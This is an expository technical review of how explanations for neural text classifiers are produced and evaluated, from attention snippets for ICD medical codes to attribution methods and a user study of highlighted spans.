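Code 428.20 stands for "systolic heart failure, unspecified", in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts too weakly. The paper shows the snippet that each of four methods returned for this code. The 4-gram at the centre of each snippet is listed below.

| Method | 4-gram |
|---|---|
| CAML | "to severe mitral regurgitation" |
| Max-pooling trace | "continue aspirin arg admitted" |
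| Logistic regression | "systolic dysfunction with ef" |
| Matching the code's description | "artery systolic pressure is" |

A physician marked the logistic regression snippet as highly informative and rejected the other three. "Ef" is the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that a heart chamber pumps out with each beat. The snippet continues "of seen on recent echo", without the number. Mullenbach and colleagues removed every word without letters before training, so none of their models could have used the measurement.

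Logistic regression gives each word one coefficient per code, and the explanation is the 4-gram whose coefficients have the highest sum. Because the model is so simple, this is nearly an exact trace. The description matcher erred because of the word "systolic", which here is part of a normal blood pressure reading in the artery to the lungs.

CAML's snippet describes a leaking heart valve. Such leaks are common in patients with heart failure, so this one may well have contributed to CAML's prediction. If so, the explanation is faithful but reveals a weak reason for the code. The attention rule may also have missed another phrase that contributed more. The physician could have rejected the snippet in either case.

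CAML did better on code 442.84, "aneurysm of other visceral artery". CAML and logistic regression both returned the snippet "hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm", which the physician accepted.

### What the physician's marks measure

These snippets come from a test with one physician and a random sample of 100 predicted codes. For each code, the physician saw its number, its description and the four snippets, without the names of the methods. The physician was asked to select every snippet that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

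| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Matching the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Max-pooling trace | 36 | 13 |

The description matcher did as well as CAML. It compares the word stems in each 4-gram with those in the code's official description, gives rare words more weight, and returns the closest match. It doesn't use a classifier, so it would return the same snippets even if CAML had assigned its codes at random.

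It did have one advantage, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases in which no 4-gram shared a word with the description, about 12% of all pairs of summaries and codes. If those counted as failures, its 48 would fall to roughly 42, still level with logistic regression and close to CAML.

The matcher scores well because the physician was judging whether a piece of text supports a description, and text that repeats the description usually does. That may be enough for someone checking a bill. But CAML's score of 46 is not evidence that CAML used the snippets it returned, since a method with no connection to any model scored 48. Other plausibility tests in which the judges know the label have the same weakness. Including the matcher was a good decision because the result would otherwise have seemed to support attention.

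The max-pooling trace has the lowest counts, even though its network predicts codes more accurately than logistic regression. This is consistent with the missing activations hurting the ranking. However, the trace trails logistic regression by only five snippets in 100, as judged by one person, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Deleting the most attended words

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness directly in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*. They compared CAML with two later models, LAAT and PLM-ICD, that also compute attention weights for each code. LAAT processes the text with a recurrent network, and PLM-ICD uses a transformer pre-trained on medical text. The main data came from MIMIC-IV, a newer database with codes from the current ICD-10 system.

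They selected the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights, about 13 to 17% of the text. Then they ran each model without those tokens, and again with only those tokens. The table shows the percentage of the top eight codes that were correct.

| Model | Full text | Top 200 tokens deleted | Only top 200 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 66.1 | 54.8 | 48.4 |
| LAAT | 69.0 | 18.7 | 60.5 |
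| PLM-ICD | 69.8 | 36.3 | 63.1 |

Comprehensiveness is 11 points for CAML, 50 for LAAT and 33 for PLM-ICD. Sufficiency (lower is better) is 18, 9 and 7 points, respectively. These figures are losses of accuracy, unlike the probability versions of these measures. They therefore show which words the models' accuracy depends on, which isn't quite the same as which words led to a particular code.

Even so, LAAT's attention weights clearly pick out words that its predictions depend on, and CAML's do so much less. This may be partly because CAML's filters tie each attention weight to a window of several words, while the test deletes single tokens, which can leave most of an important phrase in place.

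PLM-ICD has the best sufficiency, but it loses less than LAAT when the top tokens are removed. Li and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps it recover the information from the remaining text. This is easy in discharge summaries because they often mention a diagnosis several times, just as the review repeats "did n't work".

The ranking of the models also depends on the data. CAML had only a small loss on MIMIC-IV, but on MIMIC-III the same deletion left it with only 33.0% correct, compared with 45.7% for PLM-ICD.

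### Agreement with marked evidence

To measure plausibility, Li and colleagues created RD-IV-10, a set of 150 MIMIC-IV summaries. An annotator with a medical degree marked all the text that supported each code, an average of 36 spans per summary. The comparison below uses 64 of these summaries. Recall is the percentage of the annotator's spans that a method reproduced exactly. F1 combines recall with precision, the percentage of the method's spans (or tokens) that the annotator also marked.

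| Source of the explanation | Span recall | Span F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 2.4 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| LAAT | 14.5 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| PLM-ICD | 7.6 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 33.4 | 21.6 | 30.1 |

The span F1 scores of the three coding models are very low, but they could hardly have been much higher because so many spans were selected. The main results table lists the setting as 200 tokens, though its counts match the runs that selected the top 10% of tokens for every code. For CAML, this selection produced 84,520 separate spans, compared with the annotator's 2,269. Even if these had included all the annotator's spans, F1 would have been only about 5%.

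This problem doesn't affect recall, which is still low. LAAT highlighted a tenth of each summary for every code and reproduced about one marked span in seven. Highlighting less raises F1 only a little. In a version of the task with the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD's 50 most attended tokens gave a span F1 of 2.7%.

Even people often disagree on exact spans. A second annotator marked some of the codes in 13 summaries and agreed with the first at a span F1 of 31.6% and a token F1 of 53.3%. Given this limited human agreement, Gemini's 21.6% is quite good.

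Li and colleagues gave Gemini, a general-purpose language model from Google, a summary and a code and asked it for the supporting text. It had no access to CAML, LAAT or PLM-ICD, so it wasn't explaining their predictions. It's a much more capable version of the description matcher, and it wins for the same reason. By contrast, deleting LAAT's most attended tokens destroyed nearly three quarters of its accuracy, yet similar selections barely agree with the annotator. A hospital that chose between these two explanations by plausibility would choose Gemini's, which has no connection to the hospital's coding software.

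Some of the disagreement comes from the codes themselves. In about 8% of cases the annotator found nothing in the summary that supported the assigned code. Li and colleagues mostly blame mistakes by the original coders. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Documents to Spans* that coders also relied on other clinical notes, which MIMIC-IV leaves out. Either way, a model that learns to predict these codes has to use indirect clues, so a faithful explanation will look wrong to a physician.

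Li and colleagues also tried to make PLM-ICD's attention more plausible by training it to match spans that Gemini had marked. Span F1 rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, and coding accuracy hardly changed.

### A more favourable result on MDACE

MDACE is an older dataset of this kind, with 302 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. Professional coders assigned new codes to the records and marked the evidence for each code. One team marked only enough evidence to justify each code, and another marked all the evidence in a subset of the records.

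In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) tested two modified versions of PLM-ICD on 61 of the summaries. The better one was trained with marked evidence, and its explanation contained at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases.

This doesn't contradict the near-zero scores on RD-IV-10, because the criterion here is far easier to meet. One shared token is enough, even if the rest of the explanation is wrong. The explanations are also better. Beckh and colleagues multiply each token's attention weight by the size of its gradient times input, which adds a version of the factor missing from CAML's rule. Because they drop the sign, the result doesn't distinguish evidence for a code from evidence against it. They also use annotated summaries to choose a cut-off that keeps the explanations short.

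The 80% covers every code that the annotators assigned, whether or not the model predicted it. The better model predicted only 374 of these 586 codes, so more than a third of the explanations are for codes that it would not have output. The evaluation leaves out codes that the model assigned wrongly, because nobody had marked evidence for them, yet a person checking a bill most needs explanations for those codes. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report the number of wrongly assigned codes.

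Other features of MDACE make the models look worse than they are. When an explanation shared no token with the marked evidence, it had the same meaning about half the time, often because the model had picked a different mention of the same condition. In Li and colleagues' example about long-term use of anti-clotting drugs, the only marked evidence is "plavix 75mg", although the summary also lists aspirin and clopidogrel, which is the same drug as Plavix. The new codes are also a problem because on average only 37% of a document's codes overlap with the original ones. PLM-ICD's precision on its top eight codes is 78.0% against the original codes but 55.3% against the new ones.

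MDACE also shows where description matching fails. For most codes, the marked evidence shares almost no words with the official description, and only a few, such as snoring, overlap strongly. The wording also varies much more for some codes than for others. The 133 pieces of evidence for high blood pressure use eight wordings, such as "hypertension" and "HTN", while the 20 for a history of nicotine dependence use 19. Much of the matcher's score of 48 out of 100 may therefore come from common diagnoses that doctors usually call by their official names.

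Some of the highlighted words are harder to classify as right or wrong. The models picked out "acyclovir" along with "shingles", and "anxiety" along with "depression" for a depressive disorder. Acyclovir treats shingles, but a prescription is a consequence of the diagnosis, not a reason for it, and doctors also use the drug for other infections. Beckh and colleagues leave open whether such words should count as evidence. They are a weak justification for a bill but are among the most useful words for someone checking the model, because they show that it relies on things that merely tend to accompany a disease, as CAML may have done with the leaking valve.

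### Writing the evidence before the code

In the newest approach, which involves no tracing, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to copy out supporting text and then write the code it justifies. They trained it first on about 200,000 short spans paired with codes, many of which another language model had extracted or invented, and then on 248 complete documents with marked evidence.

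On MDACE, with all of the roughly 70,000 ICD-10 diagnosis codes available, it reached an F1 of 57.2% for the codes, compared with 54.8% for PLM-ICD and 46.0% for the best GPT-5-based system in this comparison. Almost all of its evidence (98.9%) appears word for word in the source document, and the exceptions are mostly corrected spellings or expanded abbreviations. Its evidence overlapped with the annotators' spans in 74.5% of cases, and in 54.2% of cases the two spans shared more than half of their combined tokens.

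This is probably the most useful of these systems for a coder who has to approve each code, because the evidence is short and readable, and each piece is attached to a code. Writing the evidence also seems to improve the coding. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the complete documents alone, adding the evidence raised F1 from 36.8% to 43.9%.

The model writes a span before it assigns a code, but it is unclear whether it assigns the code because of that span. The span can influence the code, but the model can still use the whole document, so it could base a code on a list of drugs and cite a sentence that names the disease. Zhang and colleagues evaluate the evidence by its agreement with annotators, which can't detect this mismatch. Deleting the cited span and every other mention of the diagnosis, then running the model again, could reveal it.

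## Film reviews and classifiers with a hidden layer before the output

The convolutional review classifier ends in a linear layer, so a unit's output weight times its activation is exactly what the unit adds to a class score. Many text classifiers have a *hidden layer* between the units and the class scores. Each neuron in this layer computes its own weighted sum of the activations, replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU step) and passes the result on:

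hᵢ = max(0, wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + … + wᵢₘaₘ + bᵢ)

score = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ + c

Here a₁ to aₘ are the activations of the units, and w, b, u and c are learned in training. Each unit now has a separate weight for every hidden neuron. A hidden neuron at zero contributes nothing to the output, so only the weights into the nonzero neurons matter, and all the units together determine which neurons are nonzero.

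As a result, the same unit can raise the score of one text and lower the score of another. Suppose one unit responds to "good" with activation g, another responds to "not" with activation n, and the positive score is:

score = max(0, g) − 2 × max(0, g + n − 1)

A text with only "good" (g = 1, n = 0) scores 1, a text with only "not" scores 0, and a text with both scores −1. Adding "good" raises the score of an empty text by 1 but lowers the score of a text with "not" by 1, so no single output weight can describe both effects.

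The filter thresholds of Jacovi and colleagues don't work for classifiers with a hidden layer before the output, because their method uses output weights to decide which class a filter supports. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's network had a hidden layer of 150 neurons after its 150 filters, so they left that method out of their comparison.

### Two pairs of units

Two small cases help test the alternatives. They use functions from a toy model in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), but the example words are invented. In the first case, one unit responds to "superb" and the other to "masterpiece", and either unit is enough for a positive prediction. In the second, one unit responds to "never" and the other to "dull", and the prediction is positive only if both are active.

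backup pair: score = 1 − max(0, 1 − a₁ − a₂)

joint pair: score = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1)

| Active units | Backup pair | Joint pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

An active unit has an activation of 1, and the classifier predicts "positive" when the score is above 0.5. Both units are active in the text we want to explain. The units in each pair play identical roles, so a good explanation should give them equal, nonzero credit.

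### Leaving out one pattern at a time

Schwartz, Thomson and Smith (2018) handle the hidden layer in *SoPa* by switching off one unit, rerunning the last layers and measuring how much the score changes.

SoPa is short for "soft patterns", the classifier's units. A soft pattern resembles a convolutional filter, but it can match spans of different lengths. It has two to seven states in a row, and a match must go from the first to the last. At each step, the pattern can read a word and move to the next state, read an extra word and stay in the same state, or skip an expected word by moving on without reading. A pattern for "what a great X!" can therefore still match a text that inserts "funny" or leaves out "a".

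Every step has a score between 0 and 1. When the pattern reads a word with vector v and moves on from state i, the score of the step is:

step score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wᵢ·v + bᵢ)))

The other two kinds of step have their own learned scores. A match's score is the product of its steps' scores, so each inserted word lowers it. The pattern's activation is the score of its best match anywhere in the text.

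In film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, one pattern's best matches included "honest, and enjoyable" and "soulful, scathing and joyous", where "scathing" is an inserted word. The five best matches of another pattern, including "this leaden comedy", all skipped the same state, so training had in effect shortened the pattern. A third pattern matched "five minutes" and "first half-hour". It is hard to tell from these phrases which class the third pattern supports, so the reader needs a ranking of the patterns to find out.

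SoPa classified 85.6% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 84.8% for a recurrent network and 82.2% for a convolutional one. In a variant of SoPa, removing both insertions and skips changed accuracy only from 84.8% to 85.0%, so flexible length doesn't seem to explain SoPa's higher accuracy.

The activations of all the patterns, between 30 and 70 of them, go into a small network with two layers. The contribution of pattern p is then:

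contribution of p = score with all patterns − score with aₚ set to 0

Schwartz and colleagues repeat this for every pattern and link the most influential ones to their best-matching phrases. This takes little compute because only the small network has to run again. Zero is a sensible value for a missing pattern because a pattern that matches nothing well already has an activation close to zero.

In one favourable review, the critic concedes that the film's "seemingly opaque story" may not please everyone before praising a moving final scene. The trace marks "opaque story" as the most negative phrase, which makes sense. In another, the critic calls a band's courage inspiring, "especially for aging hippies", and the trace marks "hippies" as the most negative phrase. The classifier may have learned this quirk from its training reviews, or the ranking may be wrong. The paper shows five reviews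 and doesn't test the explanations, so we can't tell which.

For the joint pair, leave-one-out gives "never" and "dull" a contribution of 1 each. They deserve equal credit, but the contributions add up to twice the score. For the backup pair, it gives both words 0, so the list of top patterns would leave out the two words that made the review positive. A single phrase can also be left out if two patterns match it, because removing either pattern leaves the other in place.

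### Using the gradient as a temporary output weight

Grad-CAM-Text, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni adapted from a method for images, avoids the reruns. It uses the gradient, the rate at which a class score changes when an activation changes slightly. For class j and filter k, the effect is:

Eⱼₖ = max(∂sⱼ/∂aₖ, 0) × aₖ

Here sⱼ is the score of class j. If the output layer were linear, the gradient would be the output weight, and the formula would give the filter's contribution whenever that contribution was positive. With a hidden layer, the gradient acts as an output weight that holds only for this text and for small changes.

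The effect of a word w is a sum over the filters whose winning spans contain it:

Eⱼ(w) = sum of Eⱼₖ over all filters k whose span contains w

The method then merges overlapping spans by their word totals, as in the invented sentence "the plot is not very good". It finds counter-evidence by keeping the negative gradients instead of the positive ones.

In one of the paper's examples, the network classified a review of a kitchen utensil as positive with a probability of only 0.514. The first piece of evidence is "comfortably in my hand", but the reviewer had complained that the handles didn't fit comfortably. The network's filters were at most four words wide, so none could cover the whole phrase. "The handles did n't" appears separately in the longer list of counter-evidence.

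"Hope this helps someone" appears in both longer lists. This can happen when different filters select the same words and push the score in opposite directions. Grad-CAM-Text adds up the positive and negative effects separately and never subtracts one from the other, so the reader can't tell which effect is larger for such a phrase.

On the two test pairs, Grad-CAM-Text gives the same numbers as leave-one-out. When both backup units are active, a small change in either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. For the joint pair, both gradients and both effects are 1.

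Gradient times activation and leave-one-out don't always agree. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network that outputs the smaller of two values. Suppose the activations are 2 and 1, so the score is 1. A small change in the first unit doesn't affect the score, so gradient times activation gives 0 and 1. This gives the first unit no credit, even though the prediction needs both units. Removing either one reduces the score to 0, so leave-one-out gives 1 and 1.

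### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Arras and colleagues used on newsgroup posts, can also pass a class score back through a hidden layer. Each hidden neuron divides its share of the score among the filters, and each filter adds up what it receives.

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, turn these filter scores into scores for n-grams. The relevance of an n-gram is the sum over all the filters that selected it. For an output layer that makes the classes compete, they then subtract the average relevance for the other classes:

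relevance for class j = Rⱼ − average of R over the other classes

Their example is the product review "great pocket pc phone combination", which the model classified as positive.

| N-gram | Positive | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great pocket pc" | 0.0789 | −0.1132 | 0.1922 |
| "great" | 0.0822 | −0.0971 | 0.1794 |
| "phone combination" | 0.0014 | 0.0019 | −0.0005 |

"Great" adds the most to the positive score, but "great pocket pc" ranks first because it lowers the negative score more. "Phone combination" adds a little to both scores, and slightly more to the wrong one. The table doesn't show how much of the relevance of "great pocket pc" comes from the word "great".

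Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze also changed the rule for splitting the score. Suppose four inputs add −3, 2, 1 and −1 to a neuron, for a total of −1. Dividing each number by the total gives shares of 3, −2, −1 and 1, so the input that lowers the total most gets the largest positive share. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze instead divide each number by the sum of the absolute values, 7, which gives shares of −0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and −0.14.

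The original shares are wrong only if the value passed back is positive, as a probability would be. If the neuron passes back its raw total of −1, multiplying it by the shares recovers −3, 2, 1 and −1. A drawback of the new rule is that the shares no longer add up to 1 and the relevances no longer add up to the score.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the standard rule reduces to gradient times input in networks with piecewise linear steps such as ReLU. The rule therefore gives 0 and 0 for the backup pair and 1 and 1 for the joint pair, as Grad-CAM-Text does. The altered rule gives 0.5 and 0.5 for the joint pair, which adds up to the score, but still gives 0 and 0 for the backup pair.

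### Sufficient and necessary n-grams

The second part of the method is better suited to these cases because it tests the prediction directly. An n-gram is *necessary* if switching off all the filters that selected it changes the predicted class. A set of supporting n-grams is *sufficient* if the class stays the same when all the other supporting n-grams are switched off. The n-grams that count against the class stay on, so a sufficient set has to outweigh them. To find a small sufficient set, the algorithm removes supporting n-grams one by one, starting with the least relevant, until the class changes.

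These definitions describe both pairs correctly. "Never" and "dull" are each necessary but sufficient only together. Either "superb" or "masterpiece" is sufficient alone, and neither is necessary. But the algorithm tests only n-grams with positive relevance, so it would never test the backup units, which both get zero from relevance propagation. The same problem would arise if leave-one-out or Grad-CAM-Text supplied the candidates.

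The paper's examples suggest that backup n-grams are common. For "How tall is the building?", the model correctly predicted that the answer is a number. "How tall" was sufficient for this prediction, but no n-gram was necessary. One likely reason is that models with several filter widths can select "tall" and "how tall" as separate n-grams, so switching off one leaves the other. So a prediction can have no necessary n-gram even if deleting a single word would change it.

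Necessary n-grams can also reveal a weakness in the classifier. A sentiment model classified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, and "not" was necessary for that prediction. When Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze deleted it, the prediction changed to positive, and "very realistic" became both sufficient and necessary. They attribute the error to the small training set of 2,250 sentences. The rerun is more convincing than a highlighted word alone because it confirms that "not" caused the negative label.

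### Training a decision tree to imitate the last layers

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also tried replacing the last layers with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether a filter's activation is above 0.25. They trained the tree to predict the network's output rather than the correct label. To explain a text's classification, they followed the text's path through the tree and collected the n-gram of every filter on that path whose activation exceeded the threshold.

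The tree doesn't show which class a filter supports, so the method uses correlations to assign each filter to the class whose raw score rises most consistently with the filter's activation in the training texts. This assignment is the same for every text, but with a hidden layer, a filter can raise a class's score in one text and lower it in another. In the first example of this section, "good" could therefore count as evidence for a positive label even in a text where it lowers the positive score.

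For the backup pair, the tree needs to test only one unit. If the unit for "superb" is active, the answer is "positive", and the path ends before it reaches "masterpiece". The explanation then shows only one of the two words, and which one depends on how the tree was built. For the joint pair, the tree has to test both units, so the explanation shows both words. This happens only if some training texts contain one word without the other, because if "never" and "dull" always occurred together, one test would be enough.

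The larger problem is that the tree is a different classifier from the network. On Amazon product reviews it disagreed with the network about 15% of the time, even though it had more than 5,500 nodes. When the two disagree, the tree's path explains a prediction that the network didn't make. The network was easier to imitate on abstracts of scientific papers, where trees of 325 to 565 nodes reached an agreement score (F1) of 0.89.

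Simpler imitations can lose much more accuracy. Murdoch and Szlam (2017) turned a recurrent network for film reviews into a ranked list of phrases in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, giving each review the class of the highest-ranked phrase it contains. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 76.2%. One negative review contains both "is a great" and a later complaint that Hollywood "squandered the opportunity", and a classifier that uses only one phrase can't weigh the two against each other.

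### Switching units on as well as off

Leave-one-out misses backups because removing one unit leaves the other active. Chen and colleagues therefore add the opposite test, which starts with every component switched off and turns on one at a time. The table compares it with the other methods. Where an entry has two numbers, each is the credit for one unit of the pair.

| Method | Backup pair | Joint pair |
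|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Standard relevance propagation | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Altered relevance propagation | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Decision tree | shows one word | shows both words |
| Switching on one unit | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Average of switching off and on | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Switching a unit on detects the backup pair but misses the joint pair. Averaging the effects of switching each unit on and off credits both pairs equally, and the averages add up to the score. For two units, this average equals the *Shapley value*, a unit's average effect over all the orders in which the units could be added. But the average doesn't distinguish the pairs, so it's better to report both effects. They show whether a unit needs a partner (only switching it off matters) or has a backup (only switching it on matters).

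Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method gets 0.5 for every unit in the table without testing all these combinations. It compares each neuron's value with its value on a neutral reference input, so it can still assign credit when the gradient is zero. Its simpler version still gives all the credit to one unit when the network outputs the smaller of two values, but a second version divides the credit equally by handling positive and negative changes separately.

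Both tests together can still miss units that matter. Suppose a review contains "never dull" and "not boring", with one unit for each of the four words, and either phrase is enough for a positive prediction. Switching off the unit for "never" changes nothing because "not boring" remains, and switching it on alone does nothing because "dull" is missing. The same is true of the other three units, so all four get zero on both tests, and we have to test groups of units instead.

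Testing every pair of patterns would be practical for a classifier like SoPa. With 70 patterns there are 2,415 pairs, and testing each one only requires rerunning the small final network. There are 54,740 triples, and testing larger groups soon becomes impractical.

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, reduce the number of groups by considering only adjacent words. Their method starts with single words and extends phrases one word at a time, choosing those whose score changes most when a word is added. In a toy example, "very good" is strongly positive, and adding "not" makes the phrase negative.

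They also used the method to diagnose a recurrent network's mistake. In one negative film review, the network correctly treated "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score became wrongly positive only when the method joined the two phrases. A list of separate spans would not have shown this error. However, the method cannot group "superb" in the first sentence of a long review with "masterpiece" in the last until it has included everything in between.

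### Backups and joint units in trained networks

Chen and colleagues looked for these relationships in GPT-2 small, a language model, while it performed tasks such as choosing the right name to complete a sentence. They chose which connections between components to examine by switching connections off and on. In the name task, backup connections almost always came from components with the same function, and joint connections usually came from components with different functions.

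They also removed the selected connections from the model to measure the damage to its output. Removing connections selected with both tests caused more damage than removing the same number selected by switching off alone. The difference was largest for a gradient-based ranking, as one would expect from the zeros for the backup pair. However, connections whose effects add up had the largest influence on the output, so testing one component at a time may still find much of what matters.

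Shrikumar and colleagues tested a label that applied only to simulated DNA sequences containing both of two particular patterns. The task resembles text classification in that the network detects short patterns in a sequence of letters. Gradient times input and the simpler version of DeepLIFT sometimes gave one of the two patterns no credit or negative credit for this label. Using the second version of DeepLIFT in the layer after pooling corrected this.

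Overlooking units with a zero gradient seemed to matter less on images of handwritten digits. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as the input grows from zero to its actual value, gives each member of the backup pair 0.5. On the digits, it did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that few of those predictions depended on units with a zero gradient.

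## What readers learn from the highlighted spans

The tests so far mostly measure whether an explanation matches the network. An explanation can pass them and still be of no use to its reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats usefulness as a separate quality, *utility*, which is how well an explanation helps people reach a goal, such as making a better decision. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni measured it by giving people three tasks that used highlighted spans.

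### Nine methods and three jobs

Some of the study's convolutional networks labelled Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, and others sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics. Nine methods chose the highlights. Two picked words or n-grams at random. LIME picked single words, and relevance propagation and DeepLIFT each had a word version and an n-gram version. Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees, which start from the network's filters, are closest to the two-step trace.

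In the comparison task, participants saw the same text with highlights from two networks that had predicted the same class, and chose the more reasonable network. In the guessing task, they guessed the class from the evidence spans alone. In the correction task, they guessed the true class from an uncertain prediction, its probability, and the spans for and against it, without seeing the text.

Each job used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified, and showed at most three spans of each kind. For the reviews, 367 online workers took part, and three of them answered each question. Judging the abstracts required some background knowledge, so 121 people with a scientific or engineering education did this, with one person answering each question. A correct answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer scored -1 or -0.5 in the same way. The first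 two jobs also allowed "no preference", which scored 0.

The table gives the average scores, with reviews before the slash and abstracts after it.

| Method | Comparison | Guessing | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME (words) | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation (words) | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
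| Relevance propagation (n-grams) | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT (words) | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.26 | −0.03 / −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT (n-grams) | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (n-grams) | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Decision trees (n-grams) | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

### Spotting the worse network

For the reviews, the worse network had trained for one pass over the data instead of eight, and its F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the better network. Grad-CAM-Text scored highest at revealing which network was worse, with 0.07, but no method differed significantly from random highlighting. Workers who saw the same pair of highlights agreed only slightly more often than chance.

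It's hard to say how much of this failure is due to the explanation methods. A network that has trained too briefly may rely on much the same words as a better one but weigh them less well. In that case, even perfectly faithful highlights would look alike for both networks.

The two networks differed more clearly on the abstracts, because the worse one had learned each field from a single subtopic, such as quantum physics for physics. When both networks were right, the n-gram versions of relevance propagation and DeepLIFT helped somewhat, scoring 0.24 and 0.22. When both were wrong, no method stood out. This is a serious limitation, since people usually look for an explanation when they suspect a mistake.

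### Guessing the class from the spans

Results were much better when participants guessed the network's prediction from the highlighted spans. This task used only predictions the network had made with a probability above 0.9, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the network's prediction, even when that prediction was wrong. LIME, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees all scored well above random spans. On misclassified reviews they still scored 0.64, 0.66 and 0.59, so participants usually guessed the network's wrong answer. The n-gram versions of relevance propagation and DeepLIFT fell from 0.45 and 0.47 on correctly classified reviews to 0.08 and −0.01 on misclassified ones.

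This is a better test than the physician's, because participants had to recover the label from the spans, whereas the physician knew the code and judged whether a snippet supported it. But a method could do well here, like the description matcher for medical codes, without using anything from inside the network. For example, it could highlight the most cheerful words in every review that the network called positive. The decision trees are a milder case. They sometimes disagreed with the network, yet their spans were almost as good as LIME's for guessing its predictions. A high score therefore shows that the spans are typical of the predicted class, but not that they produced the prediction.

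### Correcting an uncertain prediction

The correction job used predictions with a probability below 0.7. Half of them were wrong, so a participant who always accepted the network's answer with the same confidence would average zero. Most of the averages are close to zero. On the reviews, the methods scored between 0.47 and 0.60 when the network was right and between −0.40 and −0.55 when it was wrong. Random words scored 0.53 and −0.43, so participants seem to have relied mainly on the predicted class and its probability.

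The kitchen utensil review from the previous section, titled "OK but not what I wanted", shows what information readers had. The network correctly but barely classified it as positive.

| Method | Evidence for positive | Evidence for negative |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | "comfortably", "wanted", "helps" | "not", "else", "someone" |
| Relevance propagation (words) | "are", "not", "6" | ":", "tips", "open" |
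| Relevance propagation (n-grams) | "not what I wanted", "are hard, not", "about 6" between" | "in my hand and", ". The tips open", ": These would" |
| Grad-CAM-Text | "comfortably in my hand", "I wanted : These", ". The tips open" | "not what I wanted", "not rubbery texture like", "Hope this helps someone" |
| Decision trees | "imagined . The tips" | "'d imagined .", "are . I wanted", "would be ok" |

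LIME's positive words include "comfortably", which comes from the complaint about the handles, and "wanted", which comes from a description of what the reviewer didn't get. The words look convincing, and someone who sees only them can't know where they came from. Relevance propagation gives "not what I wanted" as evidence for the positive class, while Grad-CAM-Text gives it as evidence against. After reading the spans from relevance propagation, a participant might well give the wrong answer, "negative".

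On the abstracts, poor evidence for a wrong prediction sometimes helped participants find the right class. The network gave one computer science abstract a probability of 0.48 for physics and 0.07 for computer science. Relevance propagation highlighted "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. The participant recognised these as computer science and confidently chose the right answer. Relevance propagation had the best score on the abstracts, 0.17, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think this is partly because its evidence for wrong predictions is unconvincing. LIME found persuasive words for both sides, which may have left people undecided.

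So the method that best conveyed the network's prediction was little help in correcting it. A hospital or shop that wants reviewers to catch errors can't assume that the most convincing highlights will help them do it.

### How the highlights look

Some of the differences came from the number of spans shown. When two explanations were about equally sensible, participants in the comparison task preferred the one with more spans. This probably hurt the decision trees, which gave an average of only 2.00 spans for reviews and 1.77 for abstracts. The better network's tree often needed fewer spans to reach a decision, so that network could look less reasonable.

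Participants also said they sometimes penalised a highlight that crossed a sentence boundary, such as one covering the end of "greedy algorithm." and the start of "In this paper". Convolutional filters operate across sentence boundaries, so a faithful trace will produce such spans. Trimming them at the full stop would make them look better but would hide some of the words that activated the filter.

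Overlapping spans wasted some of the explanation's limited space. For an abstract about an algebraic theory, the decision trees selected "Addition becomes idempotent and" and "becomes idempotent and multiplication", which contain eight words but only five different ones. Merging them would have left room for another span, which matters most when the explanation has to distinguish three similar fields.

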